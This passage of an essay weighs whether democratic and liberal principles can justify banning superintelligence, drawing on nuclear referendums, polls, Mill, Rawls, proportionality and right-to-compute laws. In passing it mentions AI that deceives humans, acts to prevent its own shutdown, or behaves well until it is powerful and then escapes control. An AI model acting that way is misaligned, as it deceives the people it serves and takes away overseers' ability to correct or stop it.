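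The fight over Kalkar continued after the ruling. In December 1978 the German parliament reserved for itself the decision on whether the reactor would ever operate, and it gave its approval four years later. The builders finished in the mid-1980s, but the state government withheld the remaining permits, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991. The site is now an amusement park. (Germany later closed all its reactors, and in 2016 the same court largely upheld that decision too.)

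### A referendum in Austria and a review board in Cambridge

Three months after the Kalkar ruling, Austria put a similar decision directly to its voters. On 5 November 1978 it held a referendum on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, which had just been finished at Zwentendorf on the Danube. About 64 per cent of the electorate voted, and 50.5 per cent of them said no, a margin of under 30,000 votes out of more than three million. In December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power stations, and Zwentendorf never opened.

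Supporters of the plant had grounds for complaint. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some people who didn't mind the reactor a reason to vote against it. That is a problem for Estlund, because votes meant to remove Kreisky are poor evidence about the reactor. It matters less to Waldron, because everyone's vote counted equally whatever the motive. Kreisky stayed in office and accepted the result. The losing side tried to reopen the question through legal channels, including a 1980 petition for the plant that more than 400,000 people signed. The owners of a finished and lawful power station kept it switched off because slightly more than half of the voters opposed it, which is roughly what democratic authority is supposed to achieve.

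In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant-DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that the work might create new diseases. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held crowded public hearings, and the city council asked for a pause of several months on the riskier experiments while a review board studied the matter.

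The board's eight members all lived in the city, and none was a molecular biologist. They included a nurse who was a nun, an engineer, a doctor and the owner of a heating-oil business. They met for about four months, heard scientists from both sides and held a mock trial at which the scientists argued the case. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under somewhat stricter rules than the federal government required. The council made most of their recommendations law the following month.

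Of these cases, Cambridge is the strongest evidence that ordinary people can judge technical dangers. The members started with very little knowledge, took their time and reached a more careful answer than either banning the research or leaving it unrestricted. The case also shows how a pause can serve a public decision. Harvard's scientists, however careful they were, had to wait those months because the city was still deciding. But eight volunteers chosen by the city manager can't bind 100,000 neighbours, so the council had to vote, and its members had to face the voters afterwards.

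### What Americans tell pollsters

No country has held a national vote on superintelligence, so campaigners often rely on opinion polls. The most detailed is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the firm produced for the Future of Life Institute, publisher of the Statement on Superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters had to choose between policies. Common Dreams reports a survey on the Sanders–Casar bill by the polling firm Data for Progress. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another Bryson Gillette survey.

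| Poll | Respondents | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When companies should develop "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks | 64% said never, or only after proof that it is safe and controllable; 30% said never |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% chose the ban, 66% the standards |
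| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 (from Common Dreams) | More than 1,300 likely voters | The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 (from Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% against |

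Between 21 and 68 per cent of Americans favour a ban, depending on what it covers and the alternatives offered. Most prefer a ban to no rules and prefer safety standards to a ban. Data for Progress found majorities for the bill in every political group, including 63 per cent of Republicans, but it didn't ask those voters to choose between the bill and a strict licensing system.

The two policies may also differ less than they seem to. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 21 per cent chose the ban, but 82 per cent thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that they could control it. A company that can't show this would have to stop, as it would under a ban.

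Other recent polls suggest that Americans want caution more than a stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that people wanted to slow development but not end it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards. According to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the Quinnipiac results, 30 per cent wanted to pause powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it down for the same reason. Another 14 per cent liked the current pace, and 5 per cent wanted it faster.

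People can also tell a pollster that they support policies a legislature could not enact together. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 per cent of respondents in the 2025 survey supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause. At least 37 per cent must therefore have supported both. Each policy makes sense alone, but Congress would have to choose one or enact them in sequence.

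Respondents also worry about different things. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view, and many of them may be thinking about their jobs. Waldron wouldn't object to a majority whose members have different reasons, but it would be misleading to tell a developer that most Americans think her work might kill them.

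Even careful writers can overstate what polls show. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the finding that 64 per cent wanted proof of safety or no superhuman AI at all. That poll, from May 2023, found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, which people can believe without wanting a ban.

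Polls make it very hard for a company to claim that the public wants AI as fast as possible, and they suggest that a ban need not be the project of a small, frightened elite. But they can't authorise a ban. Most citizens are never polled, and those who are have no duty to listen to Ines's side and face no consequences for a careless answer. A legislator, by contrast, has to vote on an actual text, defend it in public and risk losing her seat. The voters of Zwentendorf knew that a finished power station would stay shut if they said no.

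Americans have voted on AI in local measures about data centers. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters approved about 33 of some 45 such measures in November 2026, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Those votes give a town a good reason to refuse a building permit, but they are little help in deciding whether the country should forbid a kind of research.

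### An ignorant majority

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, explained his worries about AI to the Los Angeles Times partly by referring to *Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe out humanity. An AI engineer might reasonably ask why her career should depend on worries influenced by a film.

In Bryson Gillette's polling, respondents who scored higher on a quiz about what AI can do were more worried. Among high scorers, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. But people who already believed the critics would have scored better, because the quiz counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. They know more than Theusch does, but they also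 have more to lose from a ban, so Christiano would not simply let them decide for Theusch.

The distinction from Kalkar gives a better answer. Theusch doesn't have to know how a model works to decide how much risk to his life he will accept. But he does need a roughly accurate idea of the risk, because someone who thinks the probability is a hundred times larger than it is will reach the wrong conclusion about whether to accept it. Cambridge shows that lay people can learn enough given a few months and access to both sides, but few voters will ever spend that much time on AI. A ban that a legislature passes after long public hearings therefore has a stronger claim to Ines's obedience than one that wins a quick referendum after a month of frightening news.

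### Support that campaigners engineer

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who want a ban should be ready to use an AI accident, when public concern is high, to win the support it needs and push it through. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible or likely to work. A small accident may look like a glitch that engineers can fix, a very large one may come too late, and the most dangerous systems may behave well until they are powerful enough to do otherwise.

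Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment instead. They argue that if AI destroys jobs fast enough, angry workers and their unions could force governments to agree on a lasting ban, whereas workers who lose their jobs more slowly will find other work or blame themselves. So people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose policies that would soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They call such strategies "at the very least, ethically dubious", but less dubious than exploiting accidents, because business ethics generally allows firms to replace workers with machines.

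The plan needs some activists to speed up automation while others organise the workers who lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it might defeat itself if people found out. Workers who learned that their allies had helped to make them unemployed would probably, and rightly, stop trusting them. If a campaign works only while voters don't understand it, the resulting vote is a poor expression of what they think. On Christiano's account the problem is worse, because the campaigners have treated the voters as tools.

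Cappelen and colleagues deny that their proposal involves causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They would put extra effort into turning an accident that has happened anyway into effective policy. This is much easier to defend, because an accident is evidence and voters who change their minds after one may be learning from it. The haste is the part of the plan most likely to worry Estlund, since frightened people may exaggerate the chance of another accident. Legislators can deal with that by passing an emergency pause that expires after a year unless they renew it when they are calmer.

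They also doubt that the Oslo plan would work. They know of no case of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, partly because of labour concerns. More often the unrest only delays automation. Workers in the United States also have little influence over policy in China, so a ban based on their anger might not extend there.

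### People who have no vote

An American ban would affect many people who cannot vote on it. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If an American company lost control of a superintelligence, everyone else would be in the same danger, and if the company cured a disease, many people in other countries would benefit. People who are not yet born cannot vote on a ban either, nor can the many AI researchers in the United States who are foreign citizens.

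Under one principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that, taken seriously, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A narrower principle gives a vote only to the people a law coerces. Except in the case of the foreign researchers, an American ban satisfies this principle fairly well, because it coerces people in America. But the narrower principle also gives foreigners no say over a company that endangers them, because endangering people does not coerce them.

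Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but Czechoslovakia was building nuclear power stations near the border. One of them, Temelín, opened in 2000 about 50 kilometres from Austria. More than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition against it in 2002, but they had no vote in the Czech Republic, and Temelín is still running.

Foreigners can't vote on whether a state bans a dangerous technology, but this is a more serious objection to permitting the technology than to banning it. A ban might deprive someone in Kenya of a medicine that nobody has invented yet, while permission might expose her to a risk of death. Most people think it is worse to endanger a stranger than to fail to develop something that would help her. On that view, a government needs her agreement more urgently to permit the technology than to ban it. The difference shrinks if the medicine was very likely to be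 developed, or if AI would also protect her from other disasters.

The same applies to future people, with a complication. Future voters could still choose under a ban, because a later Congress can repeal even a "permanent" one, while extinction would leave nobody to choose. But a ban can also do irreversible harm, because people may die during a long pause from a disease the technology might have helped treat. Some countries have tried to give future people a representative. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't vote.

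Selfish voters might sometimes protect foreigners anyway. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A loss of control harms both, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for the state that wins. If the two are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that a state should join its rival's pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If its rival keeps racing, it should pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Selfish voters would therefore be much more willing to support a joint pause than a unilateral one.

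The figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, but the difference between them is a good reason to prefer a treaty. A treaty would also reduce the voting problem, because more of the people at risk would have a government that had agreed to the rules. It wouldn't eliminate the problem, because many governments don't represent their people at all.

### Nobody voted for the race either

Supporters of a ban can answer many of these complaints by pointing out that the alternative is no more democratic. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* in 2023, a handful of chief executives decided for everyone else that smarter-than-human AI should exist. In a poll it reported, 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Theusch told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

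Free people don't normally need a vote before they do something. In a liberal country, whoever wants to forbid an activity has to give reasons, and those who want to continue it don't. This is a good rule for ordinary activities like cycling. It is less convincing for an activity whose own leaders say it might kill everyone, because by continuing without giving reasons they make a decision for other people as well as for themselves.

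American voters have also had some say. They elected a president who openly opposes restrictions on AI, and members of Congress who have so far passed none. In November 2026, as Landes reports, they gave the Democrats control of both chambers, and some Democrats want the ban. But people vote for a party for many reasons, and a legislature can leave an activity alone without ever deciding to allow it. The German judges wanted parliament to actually decide whether the country should have nuclear power. They could insist on a decision because Maas had a state permit to challenge. An American who objects to a training run has no federal permit to challenge in court, so nothing forces Congress to decide.

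If Congress held long hearings and then rejected the ban, the ban's supporters would have to accept that result, just as they expect Ines to accept a vote for the ban.

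## What limits do liberal principles set?

A majority can treat Ines fairly and still ask too much of her. Anyone who wants to forbid an activity, including a majority, must give reasons. Philosophers call this rule the presumption of liberty, and John Stuart Mill relied on it in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) when he put the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". Ines therefore doesn't have to show that her training run would do anyone any good.

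### Harm without blame

Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that the government may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Her own good is not enough, and neither is other people's disgust, so Kass's appeal to repugnance is no reason for a ban under this principle.

The harm principle can justify stopping people who have done nothing wrong, because its test is whether coercion would prevent harm. In a quarantine, for example, a health officer may order an airline passenger to stay at home because the man in the next seat had a deadly infection. She did nothing wrong by sitting there, and she probably isn't infected. But the officer can't tell in time which passengers are infected, so he keeps all of them at home.

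Some philosophers read Mill more narrowly. D. G. Brown argued in 1972 that Mill lets the state interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful, which would mean the state could not interfere with Ines's safe run. David Lyons replied in 1979 that Mill also lets the state compel people to testify in court and to help defend the country. A witness who stays silent may have harmed nobody, but requiring witnesses to testify prevents a good deal of harm. Lyons's reading fits Mill's examples better, but it protects Ines much less, because a government can claim that almost any restriction prevents some harm.

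Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that a person harms someone, in the sense relevant to criminal law, only if her wrongful conduct sets back that person's interests. This is a sensible condition for making conduct a crime, but a poor guide to whom the state may stop, because an infected passenger who coughs innocently makes her neighbours just as ill as one who coughs on purpose.

Mill didn't think that preventing harm was enough to justify a ban. He wrote that the state could rightly prohibit the sale of poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded who had bought the poison and why. A register works for poison because each misuse kills a few people and the police can look for the buyer afterwards. It would be little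 use against an AI system that had escaped everyone's control. Still, it seems right to follow Mill's order of reasoning for AI, first accepting that a serious danger entitles the state to act and then asking how much the action needs to restrict freedom.

Mill also thought some losses do not justify coercion. When one candidate wins a post, the others are worse off, but he thought they had no right to protection unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force. By the same reasoning, warehouse workers who lose their jobs to robots may have a strong claim to an income or retraining, but not to a ban on robots. So the harm principle supports the fear of catastrophe in Sanders's data center bill much better than the bill's findings about jobs.

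### Reasons that everyone could accept

Preventing extinction is a reason that nearly everyone accepts. The trouble is that many reasonable people don't think extinction is likely.

John Rawls held in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens should justify the most important laws to each other with "public reasons", which all reasonable citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. This requirement allows a ban on rotten pork but rules out banning pork on the ground that God forbids it. Boyd's worry about artificial lovers is hard to present as a public reason because it depends on a particular view of how people should live.

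Rawls applied a similar restriction to facts. Citizens may appeal to common sense, and to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Forecasts about superintelligence are very controversial. Read strictly, Rawls's rule would stop Congress from basing a ban on Scher and colleagues' argument about extinction. It would also stop Congress from relying on a confident forecast of a good outcome. If Congress can rely on neither, the presumption of liberty favors Ines.

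That reading seems too strict. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, when scientists were still debating how badly they damaged the ozone layer. It seems implausible that liberal principles required the government to wait until that debate was settled.

Jonathan Quong handles the problem better in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He distinguishes disputes in which people have no common standard, such as those between believers and atheists about God's commands, from disputes in which people share a standard but disagree about what follows from it. Ines and a legislator who wants to stop her have the second kind of dispute. Both care about people's lives and accept that evidence should settle how dangerous a model is, but they read the evidence differently. On Quong's view, a law can rest on one side of such a dispute and still respect the people on the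 other side.

A legislator can also justify precautions without choosing a forecast. Some well-informed people, including heads of AI companies, think a catastrophe is possible, and nobody has shown how to rule it out. These facts are uncontroversial, and Ines can accept both while thinking that the fear is mistaken. Both facts are public reasons for taking precautions, though they leave open how probable a disaster must be before the state may go as far as a ban.

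Gerald Gaus set a harder test in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He argued that each reasonable person must have sufficient reason of her own to endorse a rule, and that otherwise people stay free. If Ines reasonably believes that the danger is negligible, she may well prefer no rule to a ban, so the ban isn't justified to her. This test gives her freedom more weight than Rawls does. But it faces the same difficulty as Hansson's dilemma about consent, because one confident developer could block a rule that protects everybody else, while those who would bear the risk get no veto over her.

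In *Public Wrongs and Public Reason* (2016), the legal philosopher Chad Flanders claims that a public wrong is simply the violation of a publicly justified law. If so, breaking the ban in Ines's case was a public wrong as long as the ban rests on reasons that citizens could accept. The judge doesn't also have to find a cheated rival or a value at the core of the community's life.

Flanders's view has an advantage over Duff's. Edwards and Simester complained that calling something a public wrong may just assert that officials ought to punish it, but public justification is a separate test that a law can fail. But on Flanders's view, murder and an unauthorised training run are crimes for the same kind of reason. Most people think that murder is a crime because of what the murderer does to his victim, and that the law merely recognises this. Flanders can say that the reasons for the law against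 murder are far weightier, so breaking it is far worse. That explains the difference in seriousness, but it still makes the victim seem less important than she is.

His account also allows Ines to concede that breaking a justified law is wrong but deny that this law is justified, because a milder one would have been enough.

### Four steps for a ban on frontier training

Courts in many countries can test that reply with the four-step proportionality test. A restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for that aim, have no milder alternative that would work equally well, and impose burdens that are not out of proportion to its benefit.

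German judges applied an early version of the proportionality test in 1958, in the case of a pharmacist whom Bavaria had refused a licence because it thought his town didn't need another pharmacy. Bavaria feared that pharmacists who competed too hard would sell drugs carelessly. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the pharmacist. It said that the state needs a stronger reason to keep people out of an occupation than to regulate how they work, and the strongest reason if applicants can't overcome the barrier through their own skill. A ban on training frontier AI models is such a barrier. The court allowed these barriers only against a serious danger to an especially important public good, and the danger had to be proven or highly probable. A catastrophe from AI would be serious enough, but people disagree about how probable it is.

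**A ban must have a legitimate aim.** Preventing mass death is clearly legitimate. Protecting workers is too, but that aim would need to be justified separately at each later step. Punishing "oligarchs" for being rich would not be a legitimate aim.

To be suitable, a ban must help solve the problem, though it needn't solve all of it. A national ban might slow the leading companies, or it might only let a less careful foreign company take the lead. Judges usually defer to legislators on predictions like this, so a national ban would probably pass this test, and a treaty would pass it more easily.

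**Necessity.** Most of the argument belongs at this step, because a state has several milder measures to choose from.

| Measure | What a developer may still do | Main weakness against a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Train any model, and pay for the harm it causes | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Mandatory testing | Train any model, but release only those that pass | Tests can miss a danger, and a model may be dangerous before release |
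| Licensing | Train with official approval | Officials must be able to tell safe projects from dangerous ones |
| Ban | Train only below the limit | It stops safe projects as well |

To make liability work for extreme risks, Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that after a small accident, courts should make the developer pay extra damages if the same mistake could have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The company would then pay for extreme risks while it still existed and had money. This would help with dangers that cause small accidents first, but not with a system whose first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

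Testing has political support. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft backed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, relies on disclosure and audits. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with revenue above $50 million. Government-licensed private auditors would check how each company handles "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in one of several ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These ways include helping to develop a biological weapon and evading its developer's control.

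An audit like this leaves developers much freer than a ban does, but auditors can check only what somebody knows how to measure. The draft also counts a company's safety measures as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that formula, a model with a real chance of killing many people could pass if it was expected to do enough good for others.

Licensing is the most serious alternative to a ban. Suppose the regulator refused every application until a developer could prove that she would stay in control of her model. Nobody could get a licence today, so the public would be as safe as under a ban. But Ines would have a way to earn permission, which she wouldn't have under a ban. So if the regulator does its job, a ban isn't necessary, because strict licensing protects people equally well and restricts freedom less.

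A supporter of the ban has reason to question that condition. Officials with the power to approve projects will face companies with billions of dollars at stake, and one may eventually approve something he doesn't understand. A flat prohibition is harder to weaken. This is a good argument for a ban while the regulator has no staff, rules or reliable tests, the situation addressed by the temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. It is a weaker argument for a ban on superintelligence with no end date and no route to approval. The sponsors could fix much of the problem by requiring Congress to vote every few years on whether the ban is still needed.

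A government can pass the necessity step too easily by choosing its aim carefully. A ban on cars prevents more deaths than any speed limit, so it is "necessary" if the aim is to have as few road deaths as possible. Similarly, if the aim is to make AI as safe as it can be, nothing short of a ban is enough. The necessity step is pointless unless the government says how much risk it is trying to remove, so that judges can compare a ban with other measures.

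**Benefits and harms.** The last step is to judge whether the protection a ban provides justifies the harm it does. A one-year pause on the largest training runs costs some companies money and delays some useful products. A thirty-year halt could lead to deaths if AI would have helped to cure diseases. A ban's benefits are larger when the danger is greater. Its harms increase with its length and breadth, and they also depend on which freedoms it takes away, since some matter more than others.

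### Which freedoms matter most?

Running a large company's training cluster ranks lowest of the freedoms at stake. Mill called trade "a social act", one that affects other people and so falls within society's authority. Rawls left the right to own factories and other means of production off his list of basic liberties. John Tomasi disagrees in *Free Market Fairness* (2012), arguing that running a business is as central to some people's lives as religion is to others'. That may be true of a baker who built up her own shop, but it is much less convincing for a corporation with thousands of shareholders.

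Liberal principles give individual computing extra protection because people use their own machines to write diaries, organise protests and look up embarrassing illnesses, and a state that wants to control what a laptop computes has to inspect it.

Scientific inquiry has stronger protection still. Germany's constitution lets parliament regulate how people practise an occupation but gives it no such power over research, so the state may limit research only to protect another constitutional value, such as life. The state can, however, restrict a researcher's methods without restricting her questions. It already forbids experiments on people who haven't consented, whatever the scientist hopes to learn. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in 1977 that the US Constitution protects a right to research, but that the state may restrict dangerous methods. A cap on training compute restricts a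 method, since Ines may still study how models reason without building a very large one, whereas a rule against studying better algorithms restricts the question itself.

Publishing an algorithm has the strongest claim to protection under liberal principles. Publishing it tells other people what one has found, and Mill thought that freedom to publish was practically inseparable from freedom of thought.

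The state needs a stronger reason to restrict a higher-ranked activity, but that activity isn't necessarily less dangerous. Publishing an algorithm, for example, can be harder to undo than running a computing cluster, because inspectors can switch off the cluster but nobody can take back an algorithm that a million people have read.

### A right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to give computing its own legal protection. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) states that the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution include a fundamental right to own and use "technological tools, including computational resources". It requires state and local restrictions on lawful computing that infringe those rights to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana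 is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American courts.

The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the state can't achieve by less restrictive means, which restates the necessity step. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centers. The list isn't closed, so a court could add the prevention of a catastrophe. An earlier version of the Montana bill would have recognised only interests in "public health or safety". Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* praises the enacted law for those words and for requiring a shutdown mechanism, but neither is in the final text. The law still requires anyone who uses certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure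 to write a risk management policy.

The Act would not stop the bans that Sanders proposes. It binds only state and local government, and it says it doesn't override federal law. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it, or pass a specific ban that takes precedence, unless judges agreed that the state's constitution contains such a right. The Act matters more to a county that wants to keep out a data center, or to a state agency that wants to limit training, because such a limit would probably fail. Even if it survived, a Montana rule would do almost nothing to prevent a global catastrophe, because a company could move its training run to Idaho.

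Its main fault, from a liberal point of view, is that it treats very different freedoms alike. "Computational resources" covers any tool for any form of computation, so the same test applies to a teenager's laptop and a corporation's data center. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from a technology industry group, defends this by saying that the rights to speak, innovate and own property are now "inextricably linked to the right to use technology". That is plausible for the laptop, but someone can speak freely without owning ten thousand specialised chips. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' warning that large corporations would gain most, and notes that Montana's text is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts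 laws for state legislators to copy.

Other states have moved more slowly. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would explicitly protect the "development" of computing systems, but it would bind only agencies and local governments, so the legislature could still pass a ban. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists a committee's approval in June 2026 as the bill's latest step. In New Hampshire, a similar bill passed the House after a 15–0 committee vote, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), but the Senate sent it for further study in May and it did not become law. The New Hampshire House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject in January. Gizmodo reports that a bill in Idaho failed in committee, and the Mackinac Center reported in early 2026 that South Carolina's bill was still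 in committee.

South Dakota, which Gizmodo listed among the states considering a right to compute, restricted data centers instead. South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law* describes a 2026 law for data centers that draw 10 megawatts or more. The law makes them pay for the electrical infrastructure they need and bars the state from overriding local bans. The South Dakota Legislature's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens* (2026) also uses the language of rights, but gives those rights to people who live near data centers.

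### Is code speech?

The American case that researchers cite most often arose from an encryption program called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote it in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so officials told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export his work, and posting it online could count as exporting it.

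Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority said cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It concluded that the licensing rules therefore restrained speech in advance and gave officials too much discretion with too little supervision by judges. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer.

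*Bernstein* left open how far free speech principles protect software. The majority ruled only on cryptographers' source code and expressly declined to say that all software is speech. The appeals court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before it could. Other courts have since agreed that source code is speech but given it less protection than a pamphlet. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than its expressive content.

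A frontier model is less like published speech than Snuffle was. Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute a model's weights, because people don't read weights to learn anyone's ideas. Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what models write. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it protects much of this output, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is speaking when a model produces text. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

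If Volokh and his colleagues are right, a developer could fairly compare a limit on training to a limit on building printing presses, up to a point. Restricting presses to silence newspapers would violate free speech, even though a press is only a machine, but closing a printing works because its boiler might explode would not. A cap on training compute likewise applies regardless of what a model will output, and its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. American courts usually apply a milder test than strict scrutiny to such a rule, asking whether it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A cap on the largest training runs would have a good chance of being upheld, while a ban on models that promote socialism would have almost no chance.

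### Banning the research itself

Some people want to ban the research as well as the training runs, and the draft treaty would ban some of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the idea in *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms.

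Yudkowsky and Soares point to a single 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. They think a few more breakthroughs of that kind might make superintelligence impossible to prevent. If people could one day train a dangerous model on ordinary consumer hardware, the state would have to impose much more onerous controls, and those controls would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that better algorithms are as deadly as better hardware. They call this "very bad news" and say they wish it were not true.

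Supporters of the research ban can defend it as a way to save freedom, since it would silence a few thousand specialists now to avoid policing everyone's laptop later. Anyone who accepts a cap on computing power has to take this argument seriously, because the cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and they expect that some would form underground networks to share results. They guess that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest as they would with someone who enriched uranium in a garage. They give no evidence for the figure. High compliance is plausible for corporations, which have offices and lawyers, but less so for researchers, some of whom would regard publishing as a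 duty.

The comparison with uranium also leaves out the difficulty that inspectors looking for algorithms would have to read papers, emails and notebooks, which freedom of expression exists to protect. Uranium inspectors look for a metal and the equipment to process it.

Free speech doesn't protect every publication. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), T. M. Scanlon described an inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas in a kitchen out of petrol, table salt and urine. Scanlon thought the state could stop him from handing out the recipe, because it gives people who already want to kill the means to do so. By contrast, he held that the state may not suppress an argument on the grounds that it might persuade people to do harm, since that would treat them as unable to judge for themselves.

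An algorithm that let anyone build an uncontrollable superintelligence at home would be like the recipe, and a liberal could consistently forbid its publication. But hardly any AI research resembles such an algorithm. A paper that makes training 5 per cent cheaper helps a hospital as much as a reckless company, and nobody can predict which paper will be the next breakthrough like the 2017 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know whether superintelligence is one breakthrough away or five. A ban broad enough to catch the breakthrough would therefore stop many harmless papers.

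In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had put together from public sources and interviews. The government gave up about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. The case shows that even a liberal state will claim the power to suppress dangerous knowledge, and that suppression can fail badly once several people can work the knowledge out.

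Some measures are milder than a criminal ban on publishing. The government could stop funding research that makes training cheaper, and companies could keep such results secret, as many already do for commercial reasons. Universities could submit a narrow class of papers for voluntary review, which an American study group recommended for cryptography in 1981. A criminal ban that everyone obeyed would work better than any of these. But a cap on training compute gives the state some years before better algorithms make the cap useless, and during that time the state hasn't shown that it needs to make publishing a crime.

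### Power for the state, or for whoever has the machines

Whoever enforces a ban might misuse that power. A regulator who can enter data centers and demand records could harass companies that criticise the government. Youngjae Lee warns that criminal law easily becomes a source of oppression, and this applies to good bans as well as bad ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that states already have the power to ban dangerous technology and have used it on chemical weapons. They add that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They say one more ban would be a big deal for the AI industry but "a drop in the bucket" for society. They agree that the bar for state intervention should be high, and think superintelligence easily meets it.

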